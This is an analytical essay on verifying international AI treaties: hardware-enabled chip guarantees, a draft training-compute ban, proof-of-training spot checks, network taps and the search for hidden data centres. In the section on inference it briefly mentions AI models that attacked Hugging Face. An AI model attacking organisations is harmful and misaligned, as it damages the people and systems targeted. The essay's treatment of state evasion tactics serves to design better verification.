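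Based on the CNAS figures, a programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks hardware rules depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that the leverage this provides could fade by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. These dates are also guesses, but they leave little time for delays.

The $30 million is at least in the right range. Petrie and Aarne's plan has four parts and costs $10 million to $100 million. By their estimates, the parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, though some of the work is open-ended. If a person-year cost $300,000, that would be $15 million to $27 million, which would leave little for manufacturing test chips or fitting the parts together.

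### Objections and replies

**Chips already sold.** Millions of existing chips have no guarantee processor, and a new rule wouldn't add one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records, a registry, and a recall to retrofit some of the chips. They expect good coverage because a fairly small number of companies own most of the existing chips. But they accept that a census could not prove that no government has a secret data centre, and retrofitted parts are easier to detach than built-in ones. Older chips also remain useful for running and adapting models long after they are too slow to train the best ones.

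Whoever can sign new rules controls every chip that enforces them, and Ammann and Dalrymple don't say who that should be. The longer reports propose sharing the power among several states. If there are *n* signers and an update needs *k* signatures, any *k* of them can impose a rule and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. For example, if five governments hold keys and an update needs three signatures, three governments can impose a rule on the other two. If an update needs all five signatures, no government can be outvoted, but any one of them can veto a security fix.

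Aarne and Petrie describe how a state with a veto could secretly find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign any change while everyone else remains bound. They concede that this possibility alone might make enforced rules unacceptable to major powers. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement in which chips only report would probably be more stable, since other states could respond as soon as they detected cheating.

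**New security flaws.** A processor that can stop an AI chip is an attractive target for attackers, as Nvidia argued when it opposed kill switches. FlexHEG's designers would publish the design, keep the self-destruct circuit separate so that nobody could trigger it remotely, and perhaps have rival blocs each supply a processor and require the processors' outputs to match. They would also take finished devices apart to look for backdoors. If inspectors examined one device in 1,000 and a factory had compromised 1,000 of them, the chance of picking at least one compromised device would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be under 10%. Inspectors would also have to recognise the backdoor in any compromised device they picked.

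These are reasonable defences against large-scale cheating. They are weaker against theft because, as Aarne and Petrie note, stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device. Ansari argues that hardware for treaties should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, which is more achievable, but detecting tampering afterwards doesn't recover a stolen model.

A government could use rule-enforcing chips to shut down a critic's data centre or favour a national champion. Proponents reply that chips which only report give governments no new power to coerce, that enforced rules could require several countries' consent, and that the hardware should go only into specialised AI chips, never personal devices. They also suggest a set of small or pre-approved computations that no update could forbid, though nobody could then force owners to fix a flaw in that set.

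Updates could turn a reporting chip into an enforcing one, which weakens the reply about reporting. Dalrymple originally proposed building in limits on future rules, so that chips could enforce an agreed set without ever sending information to an authority. In their joint report, Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions most likely could not do this. They added that chips can't detect malicious intent, that people would need to inspect the first devices, and that inspections require a registry of owners and locations. The memo's promise to avoid intrusive surveillance therefore holds for the contents of a model, but probably not for the chips' owners and locations.

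### Five questions for any memo

A reader can test a proposal of this kind by choosing one property that the chip is supposed to prove and asking five questions about it. For the memo's limit on training compute, the answers are mixed:

1. Is the property defined? Mostly. A total in FLOP is clear once the rule says how to treat outside data. "Safe" would fail here, because no one can yet state it precisely enough for a chip to check.
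2. Has anyone demonstrated it? Only in parts. Counters and encryption exist, but no complete device does.
3. Have independent testers attacked it? No, and they can't until there is a device to attack. The budget should include money for them.
4. Can manufacturers make it in quantity? Possibly. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate 1% to 2% in extra cost normally and 5% if regulations required it. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and the sealed enclosures would have to survive years of heat and maintenance.
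5. Could a regulator legally use it? Not yet. A law would have to say who signs the rules, whether a chip's report counts as proof of a violation, and how an operator can challenge a mistaken refusal.

Ansari advises governments to fund research on immature mechanisms and not to pass laws that assume they work. By that standard, the memo makes a decent case for spending $30 million but doesn't yet support a mandate.

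## A treaty limit on training, checked in declared data centres

Rule-enforcing chips are years away at best, so a treaty signed soon would have to work with the chips already in data centres. No treaty limiting AI training is in force. The United States and China would have to be the main parties to one, and so far they have agreed to little more than talks.

### The US–China dialogue

At their summit in September 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what a notice would contain. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to compare how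 they test advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That account comes from Bessent, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

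None of these reports mentions verification, though the two governments may have discussed it privately. Experts who spoke to VOA before the November talks expected a system for incident notices, not comprehensive rules. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

Even a working incident channel would rely on self-reporting. An American official who received a notice from Beijing might be able to confirm the incident, but not that there had been no others.

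### The limits in the draft agreement

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the full text of a much stricter agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress toward AI that is far more capable than people, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. But their text is specific enough to test, because it puts numbers on what states may do:

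| Computation in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

The prohibition starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

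For a run in the middle band, the developer must provide all its training code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both countries must be at the site, and those from either country can refuse the run. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

The draft treaty requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared data centre. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴. Ten groups of 16 working together would reach 10²⁴ in 73 days. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but somebody would have to discover that they were connected.

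Each state has 120 days to register its clusters, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so an operator can't explain a missing chip by saying it failed.

Monitoring at declared sites is continuous. It may include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, functions built into the chips, and re-runs of declared work. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. There is some precedent for such close supervision. American nuclear regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant.

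A state can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Each country must accept up to 20 of these a year and let the inspectors in within 24 hours. But each inspection needs a consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other side would still have its satellites and spies, but the veto power is a serious weakness in an agreement between states that distrust each other.

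### Re-running parts of a training run

The draft leaves the method of re-running to a technical body. The method for training, which researchers call proof of learning or proof of training, relies on copies of the unfinished model that developers already save in case a run crashes.

Suppose a company declares that it will train a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. Six times their product is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit, and the run takes 26 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. A verifier could check it as follows:

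1. Before training, the company gives the verifier hashes of the code, the data, the settings and the random starting weights.
2. During training, it saves 10,000 copies of the model at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments of just under four minutes.
3. It sends the verifier a hash of each copy as soon as it saves it, which commits the company to that copy.
4. The verifier chooses some segments at random, once the company has committed to all of them.
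5. For each chosen segment, the company loads the starting copy, the data and the code into a secure computer, which checks them against the hashes.
6. The computer re-runs the segment and compares its result with the copy that the company saved at the end, allowing for small differences.

Step 3 must come before step 4, because a company that knew in advance which segments would be chosen could train honestly in those and cheat in the rest.

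If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% false, 300 checks give a probability of about 95%. With 0.1% false, 300 checks give only about 26%, and the verifier would need 3,000 to reach 95%. For a given *f*, a very large run needs about as many checks as a small one.

In the example, 300 checks repeat 3% of the training, which a separate cluster of 50 H100s could do in about 16 days. Storage is a bigger burden. To resume training from a saved copy, the developer usually needs two running averages for each parameter as well as its weight. At four bytes per number, each copy takes up 360 gigabytes, and 10,000 copies take up 3.6 petabytes. Saving 1,000 copies instead would cut the storage by 90%, but each segment would be ten times as long, so 300 checks would repeat 30% of the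 training.

The formula is less reassuring if a single false segment is enough to cheat. The company could train honestly for two weeks, swap in the weights of a much better model that it had trained in secret, and then continue honestly. Only one segment in 10,000 would be false, and 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of including it. To look for a swap, the secure computer could measure how much the weights change in every segment, which takes far less computation than re-running them all, and then re-run the segments with the largest changes. If the company spread the swap over hundreds of segments to make each change smaller, random checks would be much more likely to include a false segment.

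A company could also cheat by declaring training text that came from a larger, undeclared model. Every segment would re-run perfectly, but much of the new model's ability would come from computation nobody had counted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists better tests for deceptive code and data among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

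Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

AI chips keep more digits, but they add up billions of numbers in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how the operator has divided the work. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow. Short segments help because they give the differences less time to grow.

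The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough. The more difference it allows, the easier it is to hide cheating, but if it allows too little, it will accuse honest developers. If an honest segment has a 1% chance of failing, 300 checks of honest segments will produce at least one false alarm about 95% of the time, by the same formula as before. To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate for honest segments would have to be below about 1 in 5,800.

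Removing the variation altogether would be better. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft posted on a forum, argues that this is possible for inference, the running of a finished model. The operator would record the chip type, the exact weights, the software, the division of work and the batch size (how many requests the chips process together). Only the batch size normally changes while the service is running. The author's proof-of-concept emulator reproduces the order of additions for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and obtains exactly the same output, but it is not optimised for speed.

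This is not a prototype for checking a training run. One commenter on the draft objected that a single unpredictable component can prevent an exact match, then withdrew the objection for inference but not for training. The commenter also thought that spot checks on training could not be done with little compute, because each step depends on earlier ones. That seems too pessimistic, since a saved copy of the model contains the results of the earlier steps, but the author agrees that training is a different problem. The author suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

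### Work that the operator never declared

A re-run can only test work that the operator has declared. Suppose the data centre in the example has 2,000 H100s, of which 1,000 are doing the declared training. At 40% utilisation, the other 1,000 could perform just over 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, enough for a prohibited run, and every declared segment would still pass.

The verifier therefore has to account for all the chips in the building. An inventory shows how many there are, which limits how much they could compute. Power readings show roughly how heavily they are being used, because an H100 draws up to 700 watts under load and much less when idle. If the operator says that 1,000 H100s are idle but they are drawing 0.7 megawatts, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

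Hidden work is harder to find on chips that are supposed to be busy. If the company achieves 40% utilisation but reports 30%, it can claim that the declared run takes 35 days and use the spare capacity on the same 1,000 chips for another 3 × 10²³ operations. To detect this, the verifier would need to know how efficiently an honest operator could have done the job. Baker and colleagues also count this as an unsolved problem.

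Power readings also can't reliably show whether a busy chip is training a new model or answering customers. *A system overview* describes an experiment by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used readings of a chip's power, temperature, memory use and similar measures to distinguish training from inference and estimate the size of the model being trained or run. Under a treaty, those readings would have to come from sensors the operator could not alter.

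Network recordings give more detail. Data travels between servers as light in optical fibre, and a simple glass splitter can send a copy to a recording device, or tap. The tap hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks about certain hashes, the operator must produce the matching data in a secure room on the operator's site, where computers check that it fits the declared work. An operator who ran an undeclared job would have to explain the job's traffic or keep it away from the taps.

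For inference, one tap could cover a few hundred chips, because relatively little data enters and leaves such a group. Training is harder to record because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates. The verifier must either treat the entire cluster as one unit or tap the extremely fast connections inside it. *A system overview* suggests recording a random sample of those connections, but engineers are still testing whether splitters work well enough at such speeds.

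An operator might also try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Stopping such leaks completely is unrealistic, so the aim is to keep them below a few kilobits per second. A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight is 60 gigabytes, which would take about 15 years to send at one kilobit per second. A leak that slow could still carry a few text answers.

Inspectors could also look for hidden work by filling a machine's memory with random numbers and asking for some of them back at short notice. A machine that had kept a secret model in memory would not have room for all the numbers and would have to fetch some from elsewhere, which takes longer. Filling the memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments with this method, but nobody has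 shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

All of these methods depend on a complete inventory of sites, because they can't detect computation in a building that the state never declared. The next section discusses that problem, which falls to intelligence agencies and investigators.

### Oxford's jointly verified data centre

The secure computer has to satisfy both the state under inspection, which fears that the computer will leak secrets, and the inspecting state, which fears that it will approve false results. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the two sides build, guard and maintain together.

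The ordinary data centre would first produce hashes of its work, using either the enclave features that some AI chips already have or new devices that record its network traffic. The operator would later send encrypted data, code and weights to the neutral centre, which would check them against the hashes. The other state could then run secret tests on the real material and learn only the results. For example, China could confirm that an American run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP without seeing the model.

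Harack and colleagues prefer to put new functions in separate devices rather than in the AI chip. A leading chip is too complex for a rival to inspect fully after manufacture, and redesigned chips would take years to come into wide use. A device that does one narrow job can be made with older manufacturing methods, and the two states could make it together.

Recent history suggests keeping these devices very simple. According to *A system overview*, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The paper therefore proposes that the states share no processors. At least three small clusters would repeat each check, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and no result would leave the room unless the clusters agreed. The only parts both states would have to trust are ones they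 could examine in a laboratory, such as glass splitters and one-way cables.

The two designs also differ on where to put the sensitive material. Oxford's neutral centre would be easier to guard than a secure room in every data centre, because there would be far fewer places to protect. But it would hold secrets from many companies and would be an obvious target for spies. With a secure room at each site, no secrets would have to leave, even in encrypted form.

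### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues don't expect any single method to be good enough. They describe six, each of which could in principle verify compliance when fully developed:

| Layer | Evidence | How a state might defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips make of their own work | Break the chip's security or corrupt its supplier | Some features are on sale; insecure chips may need replacing |
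| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Send data around the tap | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Power and other sensors, with re-runs | Physical readings that should match the declared work | Use deceptive code or data | Needs sensors and a trusted cluster for the re-runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Use a small, loyal team | Could start soon |
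| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Use staff who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Conceal the project well | Exists, but other states can't easily check the findings |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the layers "largely independent", and the scheme's strength depends on whether they are. If each of the six layers had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. But a small, loyal team would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and would probably be harder for spies to penetrate. If these three human layers failed together and counted as one, the figure would fall to about 94%. A flaw shared by several technical layers would lower it further.

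The human layers would still be useful from the start because they don't need new technology. The MIRI draft would promise whistleblowers asylum, protect their families and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation. A government running a secret project could still intimidate its staff, but any one of them might report it.

### Time, money and assumptions

The timetables don't match well. The MIRI draft would require every large cluster to be registered within 120 days. Harack and colleagues think that states can't yet verify rules on data centre computation, but could after a few years of serious effort. They say that separate devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but that the cost, time and difficulty of using them at scale are unknown. Baker and colleagues say that confidence depends on progress on the research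 problems they list, and that operators could probably get around the technical layers until then.

Scher and colleagues think that secure remote monitoring would take another two to five years to develop, and perhaps one or two years to fit to existing chips. Until then, the draft would require a state to accept resident foreign inspectors in its data centres or switch off the chips there. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips would find that hard to accept.

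There is no reliable estimate of the total cost, and the complete system does not exist, even as a prototype. *A system overview* sets a target of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The target is based on what the author thinks companies and governments would tolerate, not on a supplier's quote. At the draft's price for H100s, the 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $510 million, so monitoring equipment for them would have to cost less than $51 million, and ideally less than $5 million.

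The designs also start from different assumptions about who might cheat. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. But 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so a prohibited run could be too small for their scheme. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret AI work by armies and spies. Their approach therefore suits a strict limit better, but it would require devices and guards at many more sites.

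### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, and governments need the owner's consent to access models they did not train. But the draft also requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. That body reviews training code, so each government could presumably learn how the other's companies train their models. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's lead.

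Oxford's approach is more promising because the inspecting state would learn only whether the work had passed. Nuclear researchers have built similar systems, which examine a warhead and show the inspector a yes or no. But a dishonest verifier could make its computer report a false error, and the error's timing would carry one bit of information. *A system overview* proposes a limit on such errors, and the two sides would investigate if it were exceeded.

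A failed check could result from cheating, faulty equipment or a mistake in the analysis. A government that treated every failure as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The false intelligence about Iraqi weapons shows the danger of acting on ambiguous evidence. But if a government dismissed most failures, it could miss real cheating. The states would have to agree in advance how many unexplained failures to accept and what extra access each one allows.

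### Military data centres

The draft covers military data centres, but it allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and more use of automated checks there. Armies and intelligence agencies probably wouldn't accept it otherwise. However, a state that wanted to cheat could hide a prohibited run at one of these sites, because inspectors would have less access to it.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a possible model for a compromise. Inspectors watched the gates of some former missile factories and could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but they couldn't enter the factories. At a military data centre, inspectors could similarly measure electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a computer's work is much harder to recognise from outside than a missile.

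Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other secret equipment now, so that later inspections reveal less. They also suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which states could inspect and then move to secret locations under continued monitoring. They are much less hopeful about rules for AI in weapons, which they expect to be only partly verifiable even after five years of work. The promise to keep people involved in military decisions, which Bessent attributed to Trump and Xi, would be such a rule.

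### When training is no longer the bottleneck

A limit on training restricts what models can do only while better models need more training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ today. Nobody would have to declare that run, and 16 H100s could complete it in a week. Progress can also be sudden. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven, or about two years of progress at the yearly rate above.

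The technical body can lower the limits, but if it kept lowering them it would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore bans research that would make training much more efficient. It would check compliance by interviewing researchers, following their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which might be few enough to follow. But they accept that a small project might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and chip records would do little to help find it.

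Inference is another way around the limit. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each answer, and an operator can run thousands of copies at once. The draft mostly leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues justified this by saying that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running such models was likely to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is more than a year old, and negotiators signing a treaty today would have to reconsider it for models like those that attacked Hugging Face in July.

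If states did restrict inference, a verifier could use the replay results from 2026 to pick 300 replies at random and confirm that an approved model had produced them. Deciding whether a reply was part of banned research would take judgement, and *A system overview* proposes giving much of that work to AI inspectors. Two commenters warned that these inspectors would raise many false alarms, which a cheating state could use to persuade the other side to ignore real ones.

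## Finding chips that were never declared

Suppose a country registers 500,000 H100s but keeps another 20,000 in an unregistered building. At 40% utilisation, those 20,000 would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing power to break an agreement, someone must be monitoring it. They divide the work into three tasks:

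1. Keep monitored facilities compliant, using inspectors, cameras, sensors and re-runs of declared training.
2. Bring new chips under monitoring, by following each one from the factory to an approved data centre and refusing transfers anywhere else.
3. Find existing hidden capacity, meaning chips that were already in use when the agreement began and that nobody declared.

If the second task succeeds, the third has to be done only once, because no new chips can reach a hidden site. The first two tasks also have a crude fallback. A government can cut the power to a monitored building, and it can halt chip production because TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. The third task has no such fallback, because a government can't cut the power to a building it doesn't know about. Yet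 the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus mostly on the first task.

### What the chip census shows

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. They report that Epoch located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Both figures need some correction.

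According to Epoch AI, the 20.2 million figure is the computing capacity sold through 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak performance. One of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3, so the figure is not a count of chips. The 15% seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

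It is also out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Epoch's coverage at 26% at the end of March 2026 and 44% in September. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The share tripled in 13 months because Epoch looked in more places.

Most of the remaining capacity has probably not been deliberately hidden. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the database generally includes sites planned to reach about 100 megawatts (MW), with a lower threshold outside the United States, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. A 30 MW data centre in Ohio could be missing simply because it is too small. A treaty's register would quickly fill much of this gap. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI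 Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and they presumably know where their chips are.

The "traced" ownership figure is also an estimate. Epoch estimates total sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, then divides them among buyers, without following individual chips. In Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown, the 4.5 million H100-equivalents left over include 1.12 million owned by Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million owned by a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

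That limit isn't very informative. People would probably notice a single cluster of a million chips, which would be nearly as powerful as Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre by computing capacity. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW. For smaller clusters, knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. A company that openly owns two million chips could keep 20,000 of them at an undeclared site. Smuggled chips may also be counted under the name of whoever bought them legally. Epoch leaves them out of its Chinese total and cites an estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

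No public source measures how many chips people have deliberately hidden.

### What satellites can find

Epoch usually begins with a news report, a company announcement or a permit, and then looks for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the area and recognised buildings like ones they had seen in Indiana. The most useful signs of a data centre are cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

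Combining satellite images with public records works well for companies that announce their projects and file permits. It can work in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. But a government trying to hide a data center would not publish its permit, so inspectors would have less evidence to work from.

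Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite detection of data centres as reliable above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single test by Joshua Clymer, who built software to classify images of buildings. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

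There are also reasons to think "reliable" is too strong. Searching a whole country for a data centre is harder than recognising one in a picture, and Epoch warns that it misses many sites below 100 MW. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, which would probably draw more than 10 MW. Searches could also produce many false alarms. If software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary buildings in a country with 500,000 buildings of a suitable size, analysts would have 500 false leads to investigate.

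All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger size to be hard to hide.

### Why a lower limit is harder to enforce

If a treaty's computation limit is high, verifiers only have to find large facilities. Four of the eight proposals limit the total computation in a training run: two at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft at 10²⁴. The table shows how long a hidden facility would need to reach each limit at 40% utilisation, and what its cooling would look like from above.

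| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
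| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

A state would need to hide roughly 100,000 H100s to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. It could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month with 1,000 H100s, which would fit in a building that looks like many others. Satellites might therefore be adequate for verifying a treaty with the higher limit but nearly useless for one with the lower limit.

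The number of places to search also grows as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A hidden site of about 0.1 MW could also pass for one of millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers.

The limit would have to come down as training methods improve, and better chips could make the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. Combined with the estimated threefold yearly gain from better methods, that would let a 10 MW building do about 23 times as much useful training after two years. But its operator would have to obtain the new chips, so a treaty that succeeded at the second task would avoid the part of the problem caused by better chips.

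### Whether detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, finding hidden capacity will become intractable before the other two tasks do. They reason that the other tasks deal with chips somebody already knows about. Monitoring more of these chips costs more, but each one is no harder to monitor, whereas a hidden building gets harder to see as it shrinks.

That argument is persuasive, but they assume that the first two tasks can succeed. Their fallback for a monitored facility is to shut it down completely, which is reliable only if the government in charge is willing. They set aside legal and commercial obstacles, and they don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Methods for monitoring training without a shutdown are unfinished. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a state might find it easier to cheat inside a declared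 data centre than to hide a 100 MW building.

The second task also looks more fragile at low limits than they suggest. If a tracking system lost track of 0.01% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, those 2,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. The 2024 smuggling estimate is 50 times that number. It comes from a period of export controls, not a treaty, and an agreement that let China buy chips openly would remove much of the motive for smuggling. Still, tracking would have to be extraordinarily accurate. At the lowest limits, the second and third tasks probably fail together, because lost chips only help a cheat who can keep them hidden.

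### Evidence from suppliers, power companies and people

A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking suppliers' public statements and private documents. Sales records from before the treaty would be especially useful, since fewer people had a reason to falsify them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests using customs and financial records. If a region imports far more chips than its declared data centres could use, that would be a reason to investigate where the rest went. Banks could report unusually large hardware purchases, as they already report suspected money laundering. But these records, like an exporter's paperwork, don't show where the chips are now.

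Electricity records can help locate undeclared chips. An AI data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. The verifier also needs the power company's cooperation, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in the company's records.

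Employees can reveal a site that no instrument would detect. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case against Merrill Lynch, three people shared $83 million. A treaty could offer similar rewards alongside the asylum that the draft agreement promises. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regularly interviewing staff who have no safe way to make contact.

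Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit sources. Monitoring internet traffic would help them less than one might expect, because the heavy exchange of data during training stays inside the building. Sensors that detect vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

These sources are most useful in combination. Suppose satellite images leave 500 suspicious buildings. Electricity records show a steady load at 50 of them, and cooling suppliers can explain 40 of those, which leaves ten to visit. But the electricity check would have wrongly excluded a hidden data centre with its own generator, so a verifier should be slow to clear a building just because one kind of evidence is missing.

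### Resident inspectors and challenge inspections

Someone eventually has to go inside a suspected site. Two arms-control agreements offer very different models for this, and one suits hidden sites much better than the other.

Under the 1987 missile treaty known as the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years to watch its gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a short analysis of arms-control data by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The inspectors were always present, but only at sites that both sides had named in advance.

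The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not the site was declared. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, but under the draft AI agreement the United States or China could block an inspection alone. The host of a chemical inspection has some protection through a procedure called managed access, which lets it cover sensitive equipment or log off its computers.

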